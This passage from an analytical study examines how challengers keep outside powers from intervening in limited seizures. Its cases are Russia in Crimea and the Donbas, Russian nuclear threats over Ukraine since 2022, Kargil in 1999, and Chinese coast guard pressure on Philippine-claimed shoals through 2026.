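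Altman cautioned that too little was known about Moscow's reasoning to say why it acted. The evidence is still thin. In a Russian television film of March 2015, Putin said that he had told his security chiefs on the morning of February 23 to start work on returning Crimea to Russia. That fits the troop movements of those two days, but it is a leader's account of his own success, and a commentary in The Japan Times (2016) dismisses the film as propaganda that presents the operation as brilliantly planned. Russia also issued a medal for the "return of Crimea" that dates the campaign from February 20, when Yanukovych was still president. According to Kofman and colleagues, both Russian and Ukrainian units went on alert that day, so the date may mark only the alert.

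The most convincing account is that Russia planned the seizure but improvised what to do next. Kofman and colleagues think the military had a contingency plan, possibly dating to the Orange Revolution, Ukraine's 2004 protest movement. Russia must have revised it fairly recently, since some of the special forces that carried it out belonged to a unit formed in 2012. The confusion over the referendum suggests that Moscow decided on annexation only after the troops had succeeded. It may first have considered leaving Crimea as a *frozen conflict*, a dispute in which the fighting has stopped but nobody has settled the territory's status.

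They also suggest that Russian leaders may have waited to see how people at home and abroad reacted before deciding. No direct evidence supports this. If it is true, outsiders might have influenced the outcome even if they were unwilling to fight. Heavy sanctions in the first week of March, for example, could have made a frozen conflict look better than annexation. By the time the first asset freezes arrived on March 17, the referendum had taken place and Putin would have had to back down in public.

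Scholars disagree somewhat about how far ahead Putin was thinking. Kofman and colleagues treat the denials as an exit strategy, whereas Treisman (2018), in *Putin's Pivot*, lists neglect of exit strategies among the features of Russian foreign policy that began with Crimea. They may be describing different stages, since the denials had left Putin a way to back out until the treaty removed it.

### The Donbas

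At almost the same time, Russia also tried to gain influence in eastern Ukraine. It used many of the same tools, including denials, local proxies and a threatening army across the border, but it did not begin with a quick seizure by professional troops. Kofman and colleagues argue that Russia aimed to make Kyiv accept a federal system that gave the eastern regions enough power to block a turn to the West.

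In early March, protesters took over government buildings in Kharkiv, Donetsk and Luhansk. Their leaders were obscure local figures, such as a car mechanic in Kharkiv and a member of a neofascist group in Donetsk. By March 10, police had cleared the buildings and arrested many of the leaders. Men with military experience and connections to Russia replaced them. Girkin, who used the name Strelkov, came from Crimea to the Donbas, the industrial region around Donetsk and Luhansk. In April, armed groups captured several buildings there, and he proclaimed a republic in Donetsk. It is unclear whether he was acting on orders from Moscow. He wanted secession, which was more than the federal system Russia was officially asking for.

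Ukraine's first military response failed. Some units retreated, and in one case separatists and a crowd of civilians captured six armored vehicles from an airborne brigade without a fight. But Kyiv had time to bring back conscription, form volunteer battalions and begin retaking towns. More than 50 separatists died in a battle for Donetsk airport in late May. Russia supplied the separatists with armor and air defenses over the summer, but Ukraine kept advancing until it was close to encircling them.

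On August 24 Russia sent in perhaps 4,000 regular troops, who defeated the Ukrainians at Ilovaisk. A ceasefire followed in September. By the end of 2014 the fighting had killed more than 4,000 people. Russia began a second offensive in January 2015, and another ceasefire followed in February.

Putin kept denying that Russia had units in eastern Ukraine, even after captured soldiers admitted to being Russian paratroopers. These denials went on much longer than those about Crimea, but they did not bring Russia an easy victory. Using proxies made Russia's role easier to deny but gave it less control over events. In July 2014 an anti-aircraft missile fired from separatist territory destroyed a Malaysian airliner and killed all 298 people on board. Within two weeks, the United States and the EU agreed on much broader economic sanctions. The Carnegie commentary argues that Putin had failed to grasp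 how much such an event would strengthen Western unity.

Outsiders still did not use force, but Ukraine's response changed. Its leaders had not fought for Crimea, partly because they feared that a battle would bring a larger invasion. In the Donbas they fought even though more than 40,000 Russian troops stood across the border, and the larger invasion came only when they were winning. By then they had an army that could fight, and they had seen that restraint did not satisfy Russia.

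Local conditions explain much of the difference between Crimea and the Donbas. Crimea has only a few land routes to the rest of Ukraine, so a small force could close it off. Russia had a base there and the legal right to bring in troops. The nearest Russian military district was at high readiness because of the Winter Olympics in Sochi. Unlike the Donbas, Crimea also had its own parliament, which could hold a vote and give the transfer an appearance of legality.

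Most Crimeans spoke Russian and were used to seeing Russian sailors. Economic interest also favored Russia, where output per person was about four times Ukraine's. Ukraine's interior minister told the February council that a majority of Crimeans supported Russia. But on February 26, the day before the Crimean parliament was seized, about 15,000 people demonstrated outside it for Ukraine and several thousand for Russia, according to Euromaidan Press, a pro-Ukrainian outlet.

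The government in Kyiv also made the takeover easier for Russia. On February 23 parliament voted to repeal the official status of the Russian language. Turchynov did not sign the bill, but the vote alarmed Russian speakers. Two days later the interior minister disbanded the riot police who had fought the Maidan protesters. He had just sent their Crimean unit home. Russia gave the unit's members passports, and some helped to take over the peninsula.

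Many people in the east were equally unhappy with the new government, but few wanted to join an armed revolt. In Kharkiv and Odesa, local authorities suppressed the movement and the regional elites sided with Kyiv. Writing in the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, Kofman attributes this failure to a belief in Moscow that elites or foreigners direct all Ukrainian politics, which kept Russian planners from foreseeing how ordinary people would react. The mistake had mattered less in Crimea, because a few thousand soldiers were enough to control the territory. The separatist regions of the Donbas, by contrast, had about 3.5 million people and long land borders with the rest of Ukraine.

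## Nuclear threats meant to keep outsiders out

Since 2022 Russia has repeatedly warned other countries that opposing it in Ukraine could lead to nuclear war. None of them has sent its army to fight for Ukraine, but many have armed it with increasingly powerful weapons. Analysts disagree about how much the warnings influenced either result.

### How such a threat works

A challenger addresses this kind of threat to the outsider rather than the target. The target is already under attack, so only the outsider can still choose to stay out of the war. The threat means that entering would also carry a small chance of a very large loss. In the worked model, a 2 percent chance of that loss doubled the gain the outsider would tolerate.

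A nuclear threat can deter an outsider who doubts that the challenger would start a nuclear war on purpose, which would probably be suicidal. Schelling pointed out that a war between nuclear powers could escalate even if neither government wanted it to. One side might bomb a radar station to protect its aircraft, for example, and the other might mistake this for the start of an attack on its missiles. A challenger can exploit this danger without specifying what would trigger nuclear use. Russia's official nuclear doctrine, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), includes among its principles keeping an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of possible use.

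Both sides would suffer in a nuclear war, so the side willing to run the greater risk rather than give way has the advantage. The nuclear strategist Daniel Ellsberg analyzed threats by comparing the largest risk each opponent would accept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nuclear war would do 600 units of harm to each side, and that the disputed territory is worth 30 units to the outsider and 120 to the challenger. The outsider should give way once the chance of nuclear war passes 5 percent (30/600), but the challenger should hold on until it reaches 20 percent (120/600).

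Limited aims help the challenger here because they keep the outsider's stake low. If the challenger took more, the outsider might fear for its own territory or its allies, and its stake could rise from 30 to 100. But the gain also has to matter to the challenger, since few would believe it would risk losing 600 over something worth 5. A nuclear threat is therefore most believable when the challenger values a place highly and the outsider does not, which was nearly the case with Crimea.

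### Deterring entry and deterring aid

A challenger may want to stop an outsider from fighting (deterring entry) or from sending weapons, money and training to the target (deterring aid). Aid is harder to deter, because carrying out the threat would probably bring the outsider into the war, which the challenger wants to avoid. To punish a delivery of missiles to Ukraine, for example, Russia would have to attack a NATO country that was not fighting it. By contrast, if NATO aircraft were already bombing Russian troops in Ukraine, Russia would be at war with NATO whether or not it escalated, and escalation might be one of its few ways to avoid losing.

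A supplier can also increase its aid gradually, sending one type of weapon and waiting to see what happens before sending a more powerful one. No single delivery is worth a nuclear war to the challenger, and each one that goes unpunished makes the next warning less believable. This method, called "salami slicing", is usually associated with challengers but works just as well against them. *Weaponizing Risk* (Echevarria 2025), a study for the US Army War College, uses the term to describe NATO's aid to Ukraine.

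### Crimea and the invasion of 2022

Putin made his best-known nuclear statement about Crimea a year after the seizure, too late to affect it. In a Russian television film of March 2015, he said he had been ready to put Russia's nuclear forces on alert, according to RFE/RL's *Putin Was 'Ready For Nuclear Alert'* (2015). He also said he had been unsure whether the West would intervene militarily. According to The Irish Times' *Putin was ready for nuclear confrontation over Crimea*, he said he gave the armed forces direct orders in the first stages because he did not yet know how others would react.

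Putin had not announced in 2014 that he was ready to order a nuclear alert, so outsiders could not have been responding to that readiness. If his account is true, though, he thought the West might enter the conflict and considered using an alert to prevent it. His statement may also have been a message to the Western governments that were debating in early 2015 whether to arm Ukraine. Many experts were already wary of doing so. Echevarria cites a survey from that year in which 17 of 27 defense scholars opposed giving Ukraine whatever military aid it needed against the Russian-backed separatists, mainly because they thought the risk of escalation was too high and that Putin would go further to win than the West would to stop him.

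On February 24, 2022, as he announced the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin warned that anyone who might stand in his way would face consequences they "have never seen in [their] history". Three days later he ordered Russia's strategic nuclear forces to a higher state of readiness. Podvig (2026), in *The limits of nuclear threats*, is unsure whether Putin feared intervention. He thinks Putin was asserting that a nuclear power has special rights.

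The United States did not raise its own alert level, and in early March it postponed a routine missile test so that Russia would not misread it. Ukraine asked NATO for a no-fly zone, which would have required NATO pilots to shoot down Russian aircraft and probably to attack air defenses inside Russia. NATO refused. Jens Stoltenberg, its secretary general, said the alliance had a responsibility to keep the war from spreading beyond Ukraine, because a wider war would be "even more devastating and more dangerous".

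By the autumn Russia was retreating. At the end of September it announced that it was annexing four Ukrainian regions, none of which it fully controlled, and promised to protect them "with all available forces and means". Russian doctrine at the time allowed the use of nuclear weapons against a conventional attack only if the existence of the state was in danger. According to Podvig, the annexation looked like an attempt to present the loss of these regions as a danger to the state's existence. He considers the argument weak, because even most of Russia's friends did not recognize the annexation and Russia could have ended any danger by withdrawing.

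Ukraine continued its offensive and in November recaptured Kherson, the only regional capital Russia had taken since the invasion began. Russia did not use nuclear weapons. William Burns, then the director of the CIA, said in 2024 that there had been a genuine risk in the autumn of 2022 that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons, but that the West should not be unnecessarily intimidated. Podvig writes that nobody outside Russia knows for certain whether its leaders were considering using them.

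The threats also annoyed countries that Russia needed. The leaders of China and India spoke publicly against any use of nuclear weapons, and at a summit in Bali in November the G20 countries declared both the use and the threat of use "inadmissible". Russia had started the year by hinting at almost unlimited consequences, but it later issued a statement affirming that its doctrine set narrow conditions for nuclear use and allowed no broad interpretation.

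### Arms deliveries and Russian warnings

Western governments were cautious about sending Ukraine weapons at first. Before the invasion, Germany debated whether sending even helmets would be too provocative. In May 2022 President Joe Biden said he would not send Ukraine rocket systems that could strike into Russia. That summer the United States supplied HIMARS rocket launchers with shorter-range ammunition, and Ukraine promised not to fire them across the border. Over the next two years, Ukraine's supporters sent several weapons that Russia had specifically warned against.

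| Russian warning | What Ukraine's supporters did |
|---|---|
| Sept. 2022: the Foreign Ministry calls longer-range missiles a red line that would make the United States a party to the war | Britain sends cruise missiles in May 2023; the United States sends ATACMS ballistic missiles by October 2023 |
| July 2023: Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov says Russia will treat F-16 fighters in Ukraine as a nuclear threat | European countries deliver the first F-16s in the summer of 2024 |
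| Sept. 2024: Putin says that letting Ukraine fire long-range Western missiles into Russia would put NATO at war with Russia | The United States allows it in November 2024 |

Russia did not openly attack a NATO country after any of these steps. Instead it cut gas exports to Europe and struck Ukrainian power stations and apartment buildings. According to Echevarria, it also used sabotage, cyberattacks and assassination attempts against several NATO members. Two days after Ukraine first fired ATACMS into Russia, Russia launched a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro that could carry nuclear warheads but had none on board.

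Echevarria concludes that the warnings reduced and slowed aid to Ukraine for a time, although NATO countries still provided about $178 billion in military support between January 2022 and his study in July 2025. Aid was also delayed because some governments faced opposition at home, the United States wanted to keep weapons available to deter China and Iran, and Ukrainian crews needed time to learn to use the new equipment.

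Even a delay helps a challenger that needs time to consolidate its gains. Russia built deep defensive lines in southern Ukraine over the winter of 2022–23, while Ukraine's supporters were still discussing whether to send tanks. Those lines stopped Ukraine's offensive in the summer of 2023.

### The doctrine of November 2024

In November 2024 Russia changed its published conditions for nuclear use. The 2020 version required a conventional attack to threaten "the very existence of the state", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. Under the new version, the attack only has to create a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus.

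Under Russia's nuclear doctrine, if a non-nuclear state attacks Russia with the participation or support of a nuclear state, Russia will consider it a joint attack by both. It will also consider aggression by one member of an alliance to be aggression by the whole alliance. Russia also directs its nuclear deterrence at states that provide territory, airspace or resources for aggression against it.

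Putin publicly described the main changes to Russia's nuclear doctrine on September 25, while Biden was still considering whether to let Ukraine fire American missiles into Russia. The changes were therefore probably meant to keep Biden from agreeing, and they failed. Putin signed the revised doctrine on November 19, two days after news broke that Biden had agreed. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Updates Nuclear Doctrine, Lowering Threshold for Use of Nuclear Weapons* interprets the revision as a response both to long-range strikes and to a possible deployment of NATO troops in Ukraine. In *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) calls it an attempt to discourage support for Ukraine and does not think it made nuclear use in the war more likely.

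The joint-attack clause blurs the difference between joining a war and aiding one side, because a country that only supplies weapons could now count as an attacker. But Russia lists its conditions for nuclear use separately, and support for Ukraine is not one of them. Either the attack must create a critical threat, or one of four other conditions must apply. These include reliable data on a launch of ballistic missiles against Russian territory, and a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross the border.

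Ukraine has met some of these conditions if they are read literally. It fired several ATACMS ballistic missiles at Russia's Bryansk region on the day Putin signed the document, and has since sent hundreds of drones across the border in a single night. The conditions also include attacks that would disrupt Russia's nuclear response, and on June 1, 2025, Ukraine used smuggled drones to damage long-range bombers at several Russian air bases. Russia answered each time with conventional weapons. The conditions allow nuclear use but do not commit Russia to it, so Russia has broken no promise. But a supplier has good reason to doubt that meeting a published condition would lead to a nuclear strike.

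### The signals of 2025 and 2026

Russia had backed up its words with visible steps before the new doctrine. Janes, a defense intelligence company, lists the suspension of the New START arms treaty in February 2023 and the deployment of tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus that June. In October 2025 Putin announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. In May 2026 Russia moved more nuclear warheads to Belarus, a step that *The Bear With The Bomb* (Loss and Westgaard, 2026) includes in its analysis of Russian nuclear coercion.

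Russia often aimed its verbal threats in 2026 at Ukraine's European suppliers. In February its foreign intelligence service claimed, without offering evidence, that Britain and France were preparing to give Ukraine a nuclear bomb. Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, said Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons against Ukraine and the supplier countries if that happened, according to Eurocom's *Медведев заплаши Франция и Великобритания с ядрен удар* (2026), a Bulgarian report. Ukraine called the claim absurd. In September a reporter asked Putin whether Russia might hit military plants in Britain over British arms deliveries. He replied that this was a military secret, according to Știrile ProTV's *Medvedev avertizează Occidentul asupra unui Al Treilea Război Mondial*, a Romanian report.

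At the end of September Russia sent NATO an informal document about Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic Sea between Poland and Lithuania. Russia warned that it was ready to use nuclear weapons if NATO tried to cut the region off, and raised the possibility of striking "decision-making centers" in member states from the start of a conflict, according to Reuters' *Russia issues nuclear warning to NATO as tensions rise in the Baltic* (2026). This threat is more believable than the one over the annexed Ukrainian regions because Kaliningrad is internationally recognized as part of Russia. Russia's nuclear doctrine also lists the isolation of part of its territory among the dangers that nuclear deterrence is meant to counter.

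NATO officials disagreed about how seriously to take the document. A senior European defense official quoted in Outlook India's *Russia Warns NATO Of Nuclear Response If Kaliningrad Isolated* said that Russia had not threatened Europeans like this since the Cold War. A NATO diplomat called it another attempt at intimidation and said it would not dissuade the alliance from supporting Ukraine. Putin said on October 1 that Russia was only responding to attempts to intimidate it. He also asked whether anyone could be sure that nuclear weapons would never be used, and answered "of course not", as Mediafax's *Europa se pregătește pentru „atacuri hibride grave” din partea Rusiei* (2026) reports.

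On November 19 Putin joined the American and Chinese presidents in declaring that nobody can win a nuclear war. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*. Four days later Medvedev published an article in a Moscow law journal claiming that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia considers a nuclear strike. He conceded there that the war had not yet created a direct need for one, according to Adevărul's *Medvedev amenință din nou Occidentul cu armele nucleare*. Sanders (2026), in *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*, notes that Medvedev has limited direct power and a long record of such remarks. Announcing that opponents have crossed a threshold, and then not acting on it, also makes the threshold less frightening.

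### Did the threats keep NATO out?

Echevarria argues that Russian deterrence worked. Some critics say that Western leaders deterred themselves by overreacting to Putin's warnings. He replies that self-deterrence means holding back for internal reasons, such as moral or legal limits, whereas NATO held back because it feared a larger war with Russia. NATO did have troops available, and he estimates that about 5,000 soldiers from its highest-readiness force could have reached parts of Ukraine within days.

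Officials' explanations partly support Echevarria. Two weeks before the invasion, Biden told an interviewer that if Americans and Russians started shooting at each other, it would be a world war. Stoltenberg gave a similar reason for refusing the no-fly zone. But neither spoke only of nuclear weapons, and Echevarria also counts Russia's conventional forces as part of what deterred NATO.

There is also good evidence that NATO did not want to fight for Ukraine anyway. In December 2021, before any of the 2022 warnings, Biden said that the United States was not going to use force on its own to stop an invasion, and that its duty to defend NATO allies did not extend to Ukraine. A Gallup poll taken shortly before the invasion found that Americans sympathized with Ukraine but were not clearly willing to engage Russia to protect it. No outsiders fought for Georgia in 2008 either, and Russia did not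 need explicit nuclear threats to keep them out.

Sometimes one official gave both explanations. A member of the Biden administration, quoted anonymously by Echevarria, said that Americans were "war weary" after Afghanistan and that the government would avoid steps that could lead to a much larger conflict. Such statements are hard to weigh because a leader who does not want to fight may cite the danger of nuclear war, which sounds more respectable than a lack of interest, while one who is frightened may prefer to talk about treaty obligations.

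The timing suggests that Putin's explicit threats were not necessary to keep American troops out, because Biden had already decided not to send them. Russia's nuclear arsenal may still have been necessary. NATO bombed Serbia in 1999 and Libya in 2011, neither of which had nuclear weapons, even though it had no ally to defend in either case. But both countries also had much weaker conventional forces than Russia, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of nuclear weapons.

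Reluctance and nuclear fear also reinforce each other. In the earlier example, an outsider with a stake of 30 gave way at a 5 percent risk of nuclear war. If its stake were only 3, it would give way at 0.5 percent. Russia therefore did not need a very believable threat against governments that saw little reason to fight. Nobody can say how well its threats would have worked against governments that wanted to fight. The closest evidence comes from aid, which many governments did want to provide. Russia's threats delayed aid but in the end stopped very little of it.

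Podvig considers nuclear weapons ineffective as a tool of coercion, and seems to contradict Echevarria only because the two are judging different results. Russia's nuclear threats did not make Ukraine surrender or its supporters abandon it, but they may have helped keep foreign armies off the battlefield, which is a large benefit for a challenger.

The 2022 invasion also complicates the idea that nuclear threats keep outsiders out only when the attacker seeks limited gains. Russia tried to capture Kyiv, and NATO still stayed out of the fighting. The size of the attack had a clearer effect on aid. After Russia seized Crimea, the Obama administration declined to send Ukraine lethal weapons, but after the full-scale invasion Western governments sent tens of billions of dollars' worth. Russia did limit its aims in a way that mattered a great deal to NATO, since it did not openly attack any member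 state.

### Kargil, 1999

Pakistan tried to hold a much smaller gain under the protection of its nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following winter, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides the disputed region of Kashmir between the two countries. They occupied mountain posts near the town of Kargil that Indian troops usually left during the cold months. From some of these posts, they could shell the road that supplied Indian forces farther north. Pakistan claimed the men were Kashmiri militants.

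India discovered the intruders in early May 1999. Pakistan's planners seem to have expected the nuclear danger to stop India from expanding the war and to alarm other countries into arranging a ceasefire, ideally with Pakistani troops still on the heights. At the end of May, Pakistan's foreign secretary said his country would not hesitate to use any weapon in its arsenal to defend its territorial integrity.

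India fought back anyway with artillery, infantry, and, from May 26, air strikes. It recaptured the main peaks one at a time, losing more than 500 soldiers. But its government ordered its forces not to cross the Line of Control, even though attacking Pakistani supply routes on the other side would have made the fighting easier. Fear of nuclear war was probably one reason. Another was that India wanted other countries to see Pakistan as the aggressor, so this restraint is as hard to interpret as NATO's.

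Pakistan had wanted outsiders involved, but they took India's side on the main question. The United States and the other G8 countries called for respect for the Line of Control, and China, Pakistan's closest partner, declined to support the operation. India published recordings of telephone calls in which two senior Pakistani generals discussed the operation, which made the story about militants hard to believe.

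On July 4 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington to ask President Bill Clinton for help. Bruce Riedel, a White House aide who took part in the talks, wrote in 2002 that American intelligence had found signs that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons for possible use, and that Clinton asked Sharif whether he knew how close the danger was. Clinton refused to mediate over Kashmir in return for a withdrawal and said he had a statement ready that blamed Pakistan for the crisis. Sharif agreed to pull back. The nuclear danger had made Clinton more determined to end the crisis, and the fastest way to do that was to press Pakistan, which had started it.

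The danger may have been smaller than Clinton believed. Pervez Musharraf, who commanded Pakistan's army during the operation, later wrote that Pakistan's nuclear capability was not yet operational in 1999. Even if he was right, the signs of preparation had an effect in Washington, though not the one Pakistan wanted.

### The limits of nuclear cover

India, the target at Kargil, and NATO, an outsider in Ukraine, both opposed a nuclear-armed challenger without taking the step that seemed most likely to lead to nuclear war. India fought on its own side of the Line of Control, and NATO countries sent weapons instead of troops. Nuclear threats are too drastic to be believable against every lesser response, so a challenger may deter its opponents' strongest responses and still lose what it took. Pakistan lost the heights at Kargil this way, and Russia lost the city of Kherson even though it had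 formally declared it part of Russia.

Pakistan was also more vulnerable to outside pressure than Russia. It was short of money, depended on foreign lenders and found no major power willing to back it. Russia could veto any action by the UN Security Council, and it sold more to China and India as its trade with Europe fell. Outsiders condemned both countries for endangering the peace, but Clinton needed only an afternoon to make Pakistan agree to withdraw, while years of sanctions have not made Russia do so. A nuclear threat gives outsiders a strong reason to want the crisis to end. If the challenger depends on them, the quickest way to end it may be to make the challenger give back what it took.

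## Small steps in the South China Sea

Neither Kuwait nor Ukraine had a treaty ally when its neighbor invaded. The Philippines has been a treaty ally of the United States since 1951, but China has still taken control of waters and reefs that the Philippines claims. It has done this mostly with coast guard ships, fishing boats, dredgers and water cannon, and has not had to fight a battle.

China claims almost all of the South China Sea, and several neighbors claim parts of it. Under the law of the sea, a coastal state has rights to the fish and seabed resources in its exclusive economic zone (EEZ), which extends 200 nautical miles from its shore. In 2016 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague sided with the Philippines and ruled that China's sweeping claims had no legal basis. The tribunal did not decide who owns any of the reefs or islands. China rejects the ruling.

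### What counts as an armed attack

Article IV of the *Mutual Defense Treaty* (1951, United Nations Treaty Series) commits the United States and the Philippines each to "act to meet the common dangers" if the other suffers an armed attack in the Pacific. Each would follow its own constitutional processes, so the United States has promised to act but not necessarily to fight. Article V extends the commitment to island territories under either country's jurisdiction and to its armed forces, aircraft and government ships.

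For decades it was unclear whether "the Pacific" in the U.S.-Philippine Mutual Defense Treaty included the South China Sea, and whether "public vessels" included the coast guard. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo settled the first question in Manila in 2019. *U.S. issues guidelines on defending Philippines from South China Sea attack* (Lema, 2023) reports that the two governments agreed on six pages of guidelines in May 2023, the first since the treaty was signed. Paragraph 14 of *The United States and the Republic of the Philippines Bilateral Defense Guidelines* covers an armed attack "anywhere in the South China Sea" and names both coast guards. However, *Clarified U.S. Defense Commitments Rock the Boat in the South China Sea* (RANE, 2023) notes that the guidelines do not define an armed attack.

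In April 2024 the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., said that the time to invoke the country's mutual defense treaty with the United States would be when a foreign attack killed a Filipino serviceman. On May 31, at a security conference in Singapore, he extended this to the willful killing of any Filipino citizen, which he called "very, very close to what we define as an act of war". He said he believed the country's treaty partners held the same standard, but Washington has not publicly adopted it.

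In the worked model, the outsider's threshold was an amount of territory. The treaty adds a threshold for violence, and a challenger that stays below it can gain a good deal. If the outsider's reputation would suffer only when it ignored an armed attack, an unarmed challenger could safely take 0.20 of the territory, the same as without a treaty.

### Scarborough Shoal in 2012

Scarborough Shoal is a ring of reefs around a lagoon, about 120 nautical miles west of the Philippine island of Luzon. On April 10, 2012, the Philippine navy's largest ship found eight Chinese fishing boats there, carrying giant clams, coral and live sharks. Two ships from China's civilian maritime surveillance agency moved between the warship and the fishing boats and prevented any arrests. The Philippines soon replaced its warship with a coast guard vessel, but China had already accused it of sending the navy against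 fishermen.

China sent more ships, and by late May the Philippines counted nearly 100 Chinese vessels, most of them small boats. Chinese ports also held up shipments of Philippine bananas. In June American diplomats tried to arrange for both sides to leave, and believed they had succeeded. The Philippine ships left, but the Chinese ships either stayed or soon came back, and by July China had closed the entrance to the lagoon with a barrier. China denies that it agreed to withdraw.

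The United States took no side on who owned the shoal and did not say whether the treaty covered it. In any case, nobody had attacked a Philippine ship. China has controlled the shoal ever since, and Filipino fishermen have had "varying degrees of access" depending on its coast guard's policy, according to The Maritime Executive's *Philippines Raise Alarm Over New Chinese Structures at Scarborough Shoal* (2026).

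The United States seems to have been firmer about what China might do next. In early 2016 American officials feared that China would build an island at Scarborough Shoal. According to later press reports, President Barack Obama privately warned China's leader, Xi Jinping, not to do so in March. American attack aircraft flew near the shoal in April. China has not built an island there, although it may have had other reasons for holding back.

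### Artificial islands from 2013

In late 2013, China began building on seven reefs farther south, in the Spratly Islands. Dredgers cut up the seabed and pumped sand onto the reefs, creating about 13 square kilometers of land within roughly two years. China then built harbors, radar stations and, on three of the islands, runways about 3,000 meters long. Xi said in September 2015 that China did not intend to militarize the islands, but by 2018 it had reportedly put anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on the three with runways.

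China already held all seven reefs. It had occupied six in 1988, the year its navy killed 64 Vietnamese in a clash over one of them. In 1995 it occupied the seventh, Mischief Reef, which lies inside the Philippine EEZ. Jay Tarriela, the Philippine coast guard's spokesman, recalled in 2026 that China had described its structures there at the time as shelters for fishermen.

The United States asked China to stop building the islands. In October 2015 the US sent a destroyer within 12 nautical miles of one of them to show that it did not recognize a territorial sea there. In 2020 it restricted exports to 24 Chinese companies involved in the construction. None of these steps undid the construction, and removing the bases by force would now mean attacking Chinese troops.

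China's dredging, unlike the seizure of Crimea, did not depend on speed. Satellites photographed it for months, so outsiders had plenty of time to decide how to respond. But nothing China did on any one day resembled an armed attack, and the United States would have had to use force first to stop the dredgers.

### Second Thomas Shoal up to June 2024

The Philippines has been harder to push out of Second Thomas Shoal (Ayungin to Filipinos, Ren'ai Jiao to the Chinese). In 1999 it deliberately ran an old landing ship, the *Sierra Madre*, aground there, and it has kept a few troops on board ever since. The rusting ship is still a commissioned naval vessel, so an armed attack on it would fall under the Philippines' mutual defense treaty with the United States. The ship works somewhat like a tripwire, although the troops belong to the target instead of the outsider.

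China can put pressure on the ship without attacking it by blocking deliveries of food, water and repair materials. It blocked a supply mission in 2014 and stepped up the pressure in 2023, when its coast guard used a laser and later water cannon against Philippine vessels. In October 2023 Chinese ships blocked and collided with two Philippine vessels, and the United States renewed its warning that it would defend the Philippines (Gomez, 2023, *US warns it will defend Philippines after Chinese vessels incidents*). In March 2024 Chinese water cannon injured Filipino sailors on supply boats.

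The worst clash came on June 17, 2024, seventeen days after Marcos's speech in Singapore. Chinese coast guard personnel in small boats, carrying knives and an axe, rammed and boarded the Philippine navy's inflatable boats. They slashed the boats and took rifles that the Filipinos had packed in cases, and one Filipino sailor lost a thumb.

Philippine officials disagreed about how to describe the incident. Marcos's executive secretary first suggested it was probably a misunderstanding or an accident. The defense secretary rejected that and called it an illegal use of force. Marcos then described it as deliberate and illegal but not an armed attack, since nobody had fired a gun. The United States condemned China's actions and repeated that the treaty covered Philippine vessels. It also offered to help with the supply missions, but the Philippines preferred to continue them alone.

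In July 2024 China and the Philippines reached a provisional arrangement on supply missions, which then resumed. China had not removed the ship, but it had made routine deliveries a subject of negotiation.

### From 2025 to late 2026

Much of the pressure then moved to Scarborough Shoal. In August 2025 a Chinese coast guard ship chasing a Philippine vessel hit a Chinese navy destroyer. The Straits Times' *Rift deepens between the Philippines, China over South China Sea* (2026), a Reuters chronology, records what followed. Two days after the collision, China claimed to have driven away an American destroyer near the shoal, while the US Navy said its ship had acted in line with international law. On September 10 China approved a national nature reserve at the shoal. Six days later its coast guard fired water cannon at Philippine ships, injuring one person.

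In *Occupational Risk?* (2026), Monica Sato of the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, an American research project, measures the change using signals that ships broadcast. She counts ship-days (one ship present for one day). Chinese coast guard patrols at Scarborough rose from 516 ship-days in 2024 to 1,099 in 2025, and reached 933 in the first half of 2026, an average of about five ships at any time. Philippine patrols also increased, but only to 43 ship-days a month, compared with 156 for the Chinese coast guard.

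The Chinese ships often formed a perimeter about 30 nautical miles from the shoal, with six to eight militia boats inside it. In May the Philippines found a floating platform, six meters on each side, in the lagoon. China called it a temporary research facility. The platform was gone by June 17, but buoys remained. Sato notes that China has still not built a permanent structure or reclaimed land there.

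The quieter period at Second Thomas Shoal ended in July 2026. According to the Philippine military, a Chinese coast guard boat came close to the *Sierra Madre*, two Philippine rubber boats went out to drive it away, and a Chinese crew member hit a Filipino sailor on the head with a wooden baton (Daily Tribune, *AFP Slams China Coast Guard’s Spliced Video*, 2026). The military accused China of releasing an incomplete video to justify its crew's actions.

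Venzon's *Philippines Says China Blocked Sea Mission, First Since 2024* (2026) reports that Chinese ships turned back a supply mission on September 24, possibly for the first time since 2024. Two weeks later a Chinese vessel used its water cannon near a Philippine ship that had come to collect a sick serviceman. Daily Tribune's *China Coast Guard disrupts medical evacuation at Ayungin Shoal* (2026) reports that the evacuation was delayed by nearly ten hours, partly because the Chinese insisted on a different meeting point.

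A delivery on October 21 got through. Xinhua's *China Coast Guard monitors latest Philippine resupply activity at Ren'ai Jiao* (2026) attributes this to "approval from the Chinese side". Fan and Shen's *Philippines denies needing China's approval for resupply* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, claims that the Philippine crew answered China's questions, even giving the weight of each item. The Philippine military denies that it needs or received anyone's approval. If the Chinese account is accurate, China is gaining a say over who reaches the ship, without taking any land.

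The United States responded mainly with statements and patrols. It condemned the baton attack and called the Philippines an ally, but the statements quoted in Daily Tribune's *US Condemns China Over Ayungin Shoal Clash* (2026) do not mention the treaty's defense articles. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said a US Coast Guard vessel had helped rescue the injured sailor (Chi, *Rubio cites US Coast Guard role after Ayungin baton attack on Filipino sailor*, 2026). A coast guard vessel lets the United States be present without sending a warship. It also acts as a tripwire, because a collision with it would involve the United States directly.

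### Why coast guards and water cannon

The US-Philippines Mutual Defense Treaty covers an armed attack by any kind of ship, including a coast guard vessel. But China describes its coast guard patrols as law enforcement in its own waters. If the Philippines responds with a warship, it can therefore appear to have turned a police matter into a military one, as happened at Scarborough Shoal in 2012. The American navy would have the same problem if it intervened.

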